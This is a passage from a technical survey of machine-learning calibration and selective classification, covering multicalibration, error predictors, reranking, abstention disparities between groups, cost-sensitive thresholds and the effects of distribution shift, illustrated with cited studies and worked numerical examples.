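Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a stricter condition designed to rule out such hidden subgroups. It requires the scores to be calibrated within every subgroup of a chosen family, for example every subgroup that a small decision tree can describe. More generally, for each test function c in the family, the average of

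c(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x))

has to be close to zero, where p(x) is the predicted probability of the positive class and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. The guarantee covers only the subgroups in the family, and a richer family takes more data and computation to check.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, connect this condition to a more familiar task, which is training a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be. Their analysis concentrates on two-class problems. With squared error, a model that predicts p implicitly estimates its own expected error as p(1 − p). If the true probability is Q, then

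actual expected error − p(1 − p) = (Q − p) · (1 − 2p)

In the cancer example, the difference shows up as follows:

| Subgroup | Score p | True risk Q | Model's own estimate of its error | Actual expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Second half | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

A second model that predicts errors of 0.16 and 0.32 has therefore found two subgroups in which the first model is miscalibrated. Gollakota and colleagues prove that any error predictor that beats the model's own estimate of its error reveals a failure of multicalibration, and that any such failure can be used to build a better error predictor, except near the loss function's blind spot. For squared error, the blind spot is p = 0.5, where the error is 0.25 whichever outcome occurs. Using several losses with different blind spots avoids the problem.

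In their experiments, error predictors outperformed the model's own error estimate, p(1 − p), by more when multicalibration error was higher and in subgroups with worse calibration. An operator can therefore audit a classifier, much as Rabanser and Papernot suggested, by fitting a regression model to its errors and checking whether it predicts errors on new data better than p(1 − p) does.

The result also limits how much learned correctness heads can help. If a head clearly beats the classifier's own estimate, the information it uses could have improved the classifier's probabilities. Ideally, training would leave little for the head to find. A head can still help if it has information that the classifier never had. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere. The hospital may have a patient's history or a doctor's notes, which even a simple model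 could use to find cases where the X-ray model is unreliable.

### Reranking after calibration

The predicted label is one of the simplest ways to divide inputs into subgroups. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (Tae and Lee, 2026) studies models that judge how well a search result matches a query. Tae and Lee found that predictions with the same calibrated confidence could have very different accuracies depending on the label the model chose.

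One method fits a separate curve for each predicted label, which maps calibrated confidence to the probability that the prediction is right. Each curve can only rise or stay level, so the order of predictions within a label stays the same. The system uses the new score only to decide which predictions to accept, so the predicted labels, the calibrated probabilities and the ECE don't change.

The table shows how much the gap between accuracy and confidence varied across predicted labels at similar confidence, and how AURC changed for temperature-scaled models. To estimate how much the gap would vary by chance, Tae and Lee shuffled the predicted labels and took a value that the shuffled results rarely exceeded.

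| Dataset | Spread between labels (points) | Spread after shuffling | AURC, calibrated confidence | AURC, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | 59.8 | 4.3 | 0.557 | 0.343 |
| Alloprof-Rerank | 57.3 | 4.9 | 0.099 | 0.059 |
| ESCI-Rerank-US | 26.7 | 3.8 | 0.385 | 0.331 |
| SciDocs | 6.6 | 4.2 | 0.398 | 0.382 |
| Amazon ESCI | 60.8 | 8.1 | 0.161 | 0.151 |
| WANDS | 14.3 | 3.0 | 0.091 | 0.088 |

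A large spread doesn't guarantee a large gain. Amazon ESCI has the largest spread but a small gain, perhaps because the spread compares only the best and worst labels, one of which the model may rarely predict.

A single curve shared by all labels left the average AURC at 0.278, as expected for a correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores. Adding one fixed offset per predicted label lowered it to 0.230, and the full method reached 0.227. The offsets, which are easy to fit, therefore provide nearly all of the benefit.

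The main experiments used weak linear models, and the one for MSLR-WEB10K was right only 39% of the time. When Tae and Lee replaced it with a stronger model that was right 52% of the time, reranking lowered AURC from 0.318 to 0.286, a much smaller gain than with the linear model. They did not test the method on medical data, where it could move a rare diagnosis down the ranking if the classifier's predictions of it are less reliable than its other predictions at the same confidence.

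### When abstention widens the gap between groups

Refusing low-confidence inputs usually raises average accuracy, but it can leave some groups of people worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) calls this failure insidious because the system appears to work well unless someone checks each group separately.

Here is a made-up case with a large group and a small one:

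| | Inputs | Accuracy, answering all | Answered after abstention | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 900 | 90% | 700 | 99% |
| Small group | 100 | 60% | 50 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 87% | 750 | 96% |

Overall accuracy rises by 9 points, but the small group's accuracy falls by 10, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 49. This happens when the classifier is highly confident in its mistakes on the small group, so the threshold removes more right answers than wrong ones.

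Spurious correlations are a common cause of confident mistakes. For example, a network that has learned to recognise cows partly from the grass around them may be confidently wrong about a cow on a beach. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes the accuracy gap at full coverage as a strong indicator of the severity of the disparity after abstention.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention can still work well if the model is equally accurate on all groups before it abstains. Group distributionally robust optimisation can bring a model closer to this by training it to reduce the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. It requires a group label for every training example, and Jones and colleagues leave open how to get the same result with less information. They also studied only accuracy on the examples the model answers. In the example,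 the system answers 78% of the large group and 50% of the small one, and this difference may itself be unfair if an answer is useful.

### Rare classes and unequal costs

Rare classes cause a similar problem even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model divides the patients into two sets:

| Patients | Predicted risk | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
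| 900 | 0.01 | 9 | 891 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 41 | 59 |

The model predicts "healthy" for every patient, with a confidence of 0.99 for the first set and 0.59 for the second. If it answers only for the first set, its error rate is 1%. But it then abstains on 82% of the ill patients and 6% of the healthy ones, and it labels the remaining ill patients healthy.

Whether this is a failure depends on what happens to the patients the system declines to classify. If a doctor examines them all, the system has usefully sent 41 of the 50 ill patients to a doctor. If they get no result, the system misses most of the ill patients it was built to find.

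Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, report that standard methods tend to refuse the rare class more often. Their alternative, AUCross, is meant to raise the AUC on accepted cases, which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. This differs from the AUROC for detecting errors, which compares right answers with wrong ones.

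AUCross abstains on cases whose scores fall in a band where the two classes overlap, rather than on those with scores nearest 0.5. If the AUC is 0.85 and 5% of cases are positive, the theory puts the lower end of the band at the score that about 85% of positive cases exceed, and the upper end at the score that about 81% of all cases fall below. The algorithm centres its abstentions on the middle of this band and widens or narrows their range to reach the target coverage. To find the band without a separate validation set, it scores each part of the training data with a model trained on the other parts.

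In Pugnana and Ruggieri's tests on imbalanced data, AUCross and a simpler version of it raised the AUC among accepted cases, but the existing methods they tested did not. AUCross handles only two classes. An operator also can't tell from a better AUC how many ill patients the system will miss, because that depends on the threshold it uses to separate "ill" from "healthy".

If the operator can state the costs, calibrated probabilities give a more direct answer. Let p be the probability of disease. Predicting "healthy" costs p · m on average if a missed case costs m, and predicting "ill" costs (1 − p) · f if a false alarm costs f. If an abstention costs a, the cheapest policy is:

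- Answer "healthy" when p is below a/m.
- Answer "ill" when p is above 1 − a/f.
- Abstain in between.

With m = 50, f = 5 and a = 1, the system answers "healthy" when the predicted probability of illness is below 0.02 and "ill" when it is above 0.8. It therefore requires 98% confidence to answer "healthy" but only 80% to answer "ill", and a single threshold on the MSP cannot impose both requirements.

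This rule is very sensitive to calibration at low risks. In the table, answering "healthy" for the 900 low-risk patients has an expected loss of 0.5 each, half that of abstaining. If their true risk were 3% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 1.5 each, and the system should abstain on all of them. The usual ECE may not detect this error, because it puts "healthy" and "ill" predictions with 0.98 confidence in the same bin, where their calibration errors can cancel.

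### Refusing inputs with unreliable probabilities

Fisch and colleagues propose a different criterion for abstaining, called selective calibration. The system rejects an input when the model's predicted probability is likely to be wrong, even if the model is confident. It accepts a patient with a predicted cancer risk of 30% if 30% of similar patients with that score develop cancer.

Fisch and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and train a small network to accept or reject each example. The network's inputs include the classifier's probabilities and several measures of how unusual the example is. The training loss penalises pairs of accepted examples that have similar confidence and outcomes far from that confidence, and another term stops the network from rejecting everything. They train the network on altered versions of the training set to prepare it for unfamiliar data.

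For lung cancer, they trained this selector on 6,282 scans from a national screening trial and tested it on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. With ordinary abstention, the model mostly made predictions for patients with a very low predicted risk and abstained on a disproportionate share of those who later developed cancer, as in the rare-disease example. With the new selector, it abstained on relatively fewer of them, and the predictions it made were better calibrated. Across this task and two sets of corrupted photographs, the new selector reduced calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with standard abstention methods.

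The lung cancer results varied more than the others because there was less data. The method also depends on someone choosing suitable alterations for each task, and it doesn't check calibration within subgroups of patients. The training loss is only an upper bound on the intended measure, and it doesn't fall to zero for calibrated predictions. At a perfectly calibrated risk of 0.3, the average squared distance from the outcome is still 0.21, so minimizing the loss still somewhat favors risks near 0 or 1.

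Zollo and colleagues argue that refusing inputs is not enough, because it leaves the probabilities on the accepted inputs unchanged. Their method, selective recalibration, also fits a correction, such as a temperature, to the accepted inputs. If most inputs need a temperature of 2 and a few unusual ones need 0.5, no single temperature suits both groups, but the system can refuse the unusual ones and use 2 for the rest.

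They tested this on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in small image patches from lymph node slides. With 1,000 labelled patches for fitting and coverages from 75% to 90%, their preferred version always had a lower ECE than its correction alone. Across these tests and similar ones on ImageNet, it beat every ordinary correction in seven of eight settings. Refusing the least confident inputs also worked well on the Camelyon17 slides, so this simpler method may be enough for them.

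That was not true of RxRx1, where a network identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received. The table compares it with CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted photographs. Results for methods that abstain are averages over coverages from 50% to 100%.

| Method | ECE, RxRx1 | Accuracy, RxRx1 | ECE, CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, no abstention | 0.308 | 27.4% | 0.071 | 43.8% |
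| Temperature scaling, no abstention | 0.055 | 27.4% | 0.041 | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, refusing low confidence | 0.071 | 35.3% | 0.048 | 55.3% |
| Selective recalibration, correction fitted first | 0.036 | 21.9% | 0.030 | 50.7% |
| Selective recalibration, fitted together | 0.039 | 21.8% | 0.026 | 50.0% |

On the cell images, selective recalibration had the lowest calibration error, but the answers it accepted were less accurate than the full set of answers. It tended to refuse confident predictions, which were also more likely to be right. Refusing low-confidence inputs instead raised accuracy by 8 points but made calibration worse. An operator therefore has to decide whether people will use the system's answers or its probabilities before choosing what it should refuse. Zollo and colleagues warn that their method could create disparities between groups, but they did not measure them.

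*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) combines selective calibration with Bayesian learning, and separately studies a medical task in which the average error hides the worst cases. A system marks the tumour in an image, and its error is the share of tumour pixels it misses. If it misses 5% of the tumour in nine images out of ten and 60% in the tenth, the average error is only 10.5%. Huang instead limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average error over only the worst images.

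Huang allowed methods to exceed this limit at most 20% of the time. An existing method, which meets the limit only on average over calibration samples, exceeded it more often than that. Huang's version, which adds a margin for sampling error as the binomial certificates for abstention do, met the target. The medical tests by Huang, Zollo and colleagues, and Fisch and colleagues all measured errors on stored images, not whether doctors made better decisions with the systems' output.

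## Calibration and abstention when the data change

An operator usually fits the temperature and the threshold once, on held-out data, but the inputs keep changing, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or users start asking harder questions. Such a change is called a distribution shift, and the error-rate guarantees for thresholds all assume that none has happened.

### Lower accuracy, wrong values and lost order

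A shift in the data can lower the classifier's accuracy, miscalibrate its confidence values, or worsen their ranking of inputs. These effects often occur together, but they affect abstention in very different ways.

The table below describes a made-up classifier that gives every input a confidence of 0.99, 0.90 or 0.70 and answers only when the confidence is above 0.95. Each row covers 1,000 inputs. The middle columns give the number of inputs at each confidence and the share of those that the classifier gets right.

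| Data | At 0.99 | At 0.90 | At 0.70 | Overall accuracy | Answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 500, 99% | 300, 90% | 200, 70% | 90.5% | 500 | 1% |
| Harder mix | 200, 99% | 310, 90% | 490, 70% | 82% | 200 | 1% |
| Inflated values | 500, 95% | 300, 80% | 200, 52.5% | 82% | 500 | 5% |
| Lost order | 500, 82% | 300, 82% | 200, 82% | 82% | 500 | 18% |

All three shifts lower accuracy to 82%. With the harder mix, the scores are still calibrated, so the system abstains more often and keeps its error rate at 1% on the inputs it answers.

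When the confidence values are inflated, the system makes five times as many errors as planned, and coverage does not drop. Recalibrating on new data would replace 0.99 with 0.95, and the operator could then decide whether 95% accuracy is good enough, but no threshold on this score would restore the 1% error rate. When the score no longer ranks inputs by how likely they are to be classified correctly, every threshold gives an error rate of 18%, and the correct calibrated confidence is 0.82 for every input, so only a different score or network would help.

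A fixed temperature fails in the same way as a fixed threshold. In the earlier two-class example, the logits always differed by 4, the network was right on 90% of inputs, and a temperature of 1.82 gave the correct confidence of 0.90. If accuracy falls to 75% and the logits stay the same, the confidence is still 0.90. The correct temperature is now 4/ln 3 = 3.64, twice the old one.

When the data change, a temperature fitted on old data can make calibration worse than using no temperature scaling. Suppose an underconfident network gives old inputs a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 86% of them, so the operator fits T = 0.76. On blurred images, its raw confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 70%. The old temperature raises that confidence to 0.81, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 5 points to 11.

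### What happens to calibration

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under shift. They measured the accuracy and calibration of temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles, among others, as the test data moved further from the training data. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data but less well as the shift grew. Methods that average over several networks worked better under shift, and deep ensembles did best in most of the tests.

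One plausible reason is that the members of an ensemble all learn the same answers on the training data but may disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction. A fixed temperature cannot adjust confidence in response to unfamiliar inputs.

The networks in that study are now old. Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that calibration decayed less under distribution shift in newer image networks than in earlier generations. But abstention depends on how the confidence values rank predictions, which needs to be tested separately.

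### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet-C is a copy of ImageNet's validation images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, at five levels of severity. Cattelan and Silva used it to test whether a confidence score tuned on clean images still helps on corrupted ones. Their ResNet-50 was right on 80.86% of the clean images. They asked what share of the corrupted images it could answer while keeping that accuracy. At the worst level, the results were:

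| Score | Coverage at 80.86% accuracy |
|---|---|
| MSP | 9.1% |
| MSP, temperature tuned on AURC | 13.3% |
| Largest logit after p-norm normalisation | 15.7% |

With p-norm normalisation, which rescales each input's logits by their size, the network could answer 72% more images than with the plain MSP. So settings chosen on clean data can still improve how confidence ranks shifted inputs, even though a temperature chosen for calibration may no longer fit. This would make sense if the underlying fault is that the network assigns too much probability to hundreds of irrelevant classes, since corrupting the image does not remove that fault.

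These figures come from the October 2023 version of the paper and are not final, because Cattelan and Silva later recomputed the table. The improvement also starts from a very low baseline. Even with the best score, the network abstains on more than 84% of the images, and 19% of its answers are wrong.

### Harder questions about similar photographs

Wieczorek and colleagues fine-tuned BEiT-3 large on the visual question answering dataset VQAv2 and tested it on mixtures of VQAv2 and AdVQA. AdVQA uses images from the same collection as VQAv2, but people wrote its questions to defeat question-answering models.

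The table gives coverage at 1% risk, in percent. Two columns also give a benchmark, the coverage the system would have if it refused every AdVQA question and treated the VQAv2 questions as before. For example, when a third of the questions come from AdVQA, the benchmark for ordinary training is 0.67 × 32.2 = 21.6.

| Share from AdVQA | AdamW | AdamW, benchmark | Variational | Variational, benchmark |
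|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| 10% | 25.4 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| 33% | 11.0 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 25.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 18.7 |
| 67% | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 12.3 |

(The 37.3% is slightly higher than the 37.05% in the same paper's main results.)

Both networks fall well short of the benchmark. If they had given all the AdVQA questions low confidence, coverage would have fallen only in proportion to the number of such questions. But they answered enough of these harder questions wrongly with high confidence that the threshold had to rise, and the system then abstained on easier VQAv2 questions it used to answer.

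Counting questions were the worst affected. When a third of the questions came from AdVQA, the network trained with AdamW answered 27% of the yes-or-no questions and none of the counting questions. The variational network answered 33% of the yes-or-no questions and 1% of the counting questions.

Wieczorek and colleagues suggest that variational learning may be fundamentally more robust to unfamiliar data. Accuracy fell equally fast for all their methods, but the variational network stayed better calibrated. Its lead in coverage grew as a ratio, from 1.2 to 2.5, although it shrank from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points. The growing ratio is weak evidence by itself, because even a constant lead in percentage points produces a larger ratio as both coverages fall.

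The benchmark supports the claim better. With a third of the questions from AdVQA, the variational network falls 9.2 points short of its benchmark and the AdamW network falls 10.6 points short. With two thirds, the shortfalls are 5.8 and 8.0 points. The variational network has the smaller shortfall in every mixture, so it seems to lose somewhat less to confident mistakes. But neither network is very useful at 1% risk once most of the questions are hard.

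### What a fixed threshold delivers

These coverages, for both photographs and questions, assume a threshold chosen using the test labels, a weakness of coverage at risk that Wieczorek and colleagues acknowledge. An operator facing new data has no such labels and will probably keep the old threshold. On ordinary VQAv2 questions, a threshold set for a 1% error rate on validation data gave BEiT-3 large an error rate of about 1.2%. Wieczorek and colleagues don't report this figure for the mixtures.

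Their coverages still imply that the error rate at the old threshold would exceed the 1% limit. For example, the AdamW threshold accepts 32.2% of VQAv2 questions. When a third of the mixture comes from AdVQA, the accepted VQAv2 questions alone make up 21.6% of the mixture, so coverage is at least that high. The largest coverage that keeps the error rate within 1% on this mixture is 11.0%, so the error rate at the old threshold must be above 1%, assuming the VQAv2 questions in the mixture are typical. The same holds for every mixture and both networks.

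How far above depends on how the network does on the new questions. Here is a made-up case in which the old threshold accepts 30% of familiar questions with 1% errors, and 20% of harder ones with 8% errors:

| Questions | Asked | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2,000 | 600 | 6 |
| Harder | 1,000 | 200 | 16 |
| All | 3,000 | 800 | 22 |

The error rate rises from 1% to 22/800 = 2.75%, while coverage falls only from 30% to 26.7%. An operator who monitored only coverage might think the system was still working well.

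Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 50. On familiar questions, the system averages (594 − 300)/2,000 = 0.147 points per question. On the mixture, it averages (778 − 1,100)/3,000 = −0.107, so the operator would do better to switch it off.

### A different hospital

Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention on CIFAR-10 photographs with increasingly severe corruption and on Camelyon17, the dataset of lymph node slides. In the version of Camelyon17 they used, the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. In both cases, the classifier's accuracy on the inputs it answered fell further below the perfect-ordering bound as the data moved away from the training data. They conclude that abstention no longer picks out the easy inputs and the classifiers become confidently wrong.

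A wider gap does not establish that, though it may well be true. In the harder mix above, the score still ranks inputs as well as the available information allows. At 50% coverage on the old data, the system answers 500 inputs with 99% accuracy, and the gap is 0.01. On the harder mix, it answers 200 inputs with 99% accuracy and 300 with 90%, an average of 93.6%, so the gap grows about sixfold, to 0.064, without any fault in the ranking. To show that the ranking itself got worse, one would have to train a second model to predict the classifier's errors on the new data and see whether it beats the confidence score by more than it did on the old data.

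Rabanser and Papernot also give a limit on how much damage a shift can do. Let H be a family of functions of the input. The added gap should be at most

sup over f in H of | E_old[f] − E_new[f] |

which is the largest change in average that any function in the family undergoes between the old data and the new. For functions with values between 0 and 1, the limit is too optimistic when the system abstains a lot. Suppose it answers 10% of inputs and makes no errors. Then the data change slightly, so that 1% of all inputs move from accepted and right to accepted and wrong. No such function changes its average by more than 0.01, yet the error rate among the answers goes from zero to 10%. Like Angelopoulos's limit on selective risk, this one has to be divided by something close to the coverage. A cautious system is therefore more exposed to small shifts than the formula implies.

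### Inputs that belong to no class

Some new inputs belong to none of the network's classes, such as a photograph of a bicycle given to an animal classifier. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) extends selective classification to cover these inputs as well as altered versions of familiar ones. Liang, Peng and Sun focus on scores that need no extra training, and propose two based on margins between the raw logits instead of softmax probabilities. They report that these scores were more reliable than existing ones across a range of tasks. Like the logits margin that Cattelan and Silva tested, these scores don't depend on how much probability the softmax spreads over unlikely classes.

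Even a few unknown inputs can raise the error rate substantially. Suppose 950 of 1,000 inputs are familiar, and the system answers half of them with a 1% error rate, making about 5 errors in 475 answers. If it also answers 10 of the 50 unknown inputs, all 10 answers are wrong, and the error rate across all 485 answers rises to about 3%. Changing the temperature can't correct those 10 answers, so the score has to rank those inputs low enough for the system to refuse them.

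### Recalibrating on new labels

In their main experiments, Rabanser and Papernot measure the damage from a shift but do not test the remedies they recommend, so these experiments are not evidence that any remedy works. We can still work out what each remedy requires.

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels, and fitting a temperature doesn't take many. In the two-class example, where accuracy fell to 75%, the correct temperature was 3.64. With 100 new labels, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so the fitted temperature will typically be between 3.0 and 4.5. This estimate is imprecise but much better than keeping the old temperature of 1.82.

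Certifying a new threshold takes more labels. To show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 299 labeled answers, all of them correct. If the system answers 15.8% of questions, as the variational network did when a third of the questions came from AdVQA, the operator has to run about 1,900 new questions to get 299 answers, but only those answers need labels. If the confidence scores no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones, refitting a temperature on the new labels will not restore the ranking. The operator would have to use the labels to choose a different score or retrain the network.

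### Reweighting the old data

Reweighting makes the old labelled data resemble the new inputs, so it can work without new labels. Each old example gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where the two densities describe how common such an input is in the new and old data. Suppose an operator has 1,000 accepted and labelled scans, 900 from scanner A with 9 errors and 100 from scanner B with 9 errors. The error rate is 1.8%. A new hospital uses both scanners equally, so scans from A get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and scans from B a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error rate is 5%, which is the rate to expect at the new hospital if each scanner's accepted scans are as reliable as before.

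Weighting makes the estimate noisier. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much data remains, and here it is 360 instead of 1,000. Nine errors from scanner B account for 90% of the estimate. If the new hospital uses a scanner C that appears nowhere in the old data, no weights can correct for the difference.

A simpler correction applies when only the share of each class changes. Suppose half the patients in the training data were ill, but only 5% of patients at the new hospital are. If ill patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones, the log-odds of illness should fall by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for every patient. A predicted risk of 0.90 becomes 0.32, and the prediction changes from "ill" to "healthy". The correction requires only the new share of ill patients. Because it adjusts each class's score by a different amount, it can change how patients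 rank by confidence.

### Detecting a shift

Neither remedy helps an operator who doesn't know the data have changed. The easiest warning sign to monitor is coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, because measuring it requires no labels. In the example with harder questions, coverage fell from 30% to 26.7%. Over 3,000 questions, that drop is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

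But this alarm does not track the error rate. In the table of made-up shifts, the harder mix cut coverage from 50% to 20% without raising the error rate. With inflated values and with the lost order, the confidence scores had exactly the same distribution as on the old data, so no statistic computed from those scores alone could have detected the change. Comparing the network's internal features may reveal a new scanner, but it cannot show whether the network makes more errors on the new scans.

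Checking a sample of the system's answers measures the harm directly. Suppose the operator has people check 300 randomly chosen answers and investigates if 7 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is still 1%, this rule raises a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 2.75%, the rule detects the increase about 72% of the time, and a second sample of 300 would raise the chance of at least one alarm to about 92%. The checkers can skip the inputs the system refused and spend all their time on answers that someone might act on.
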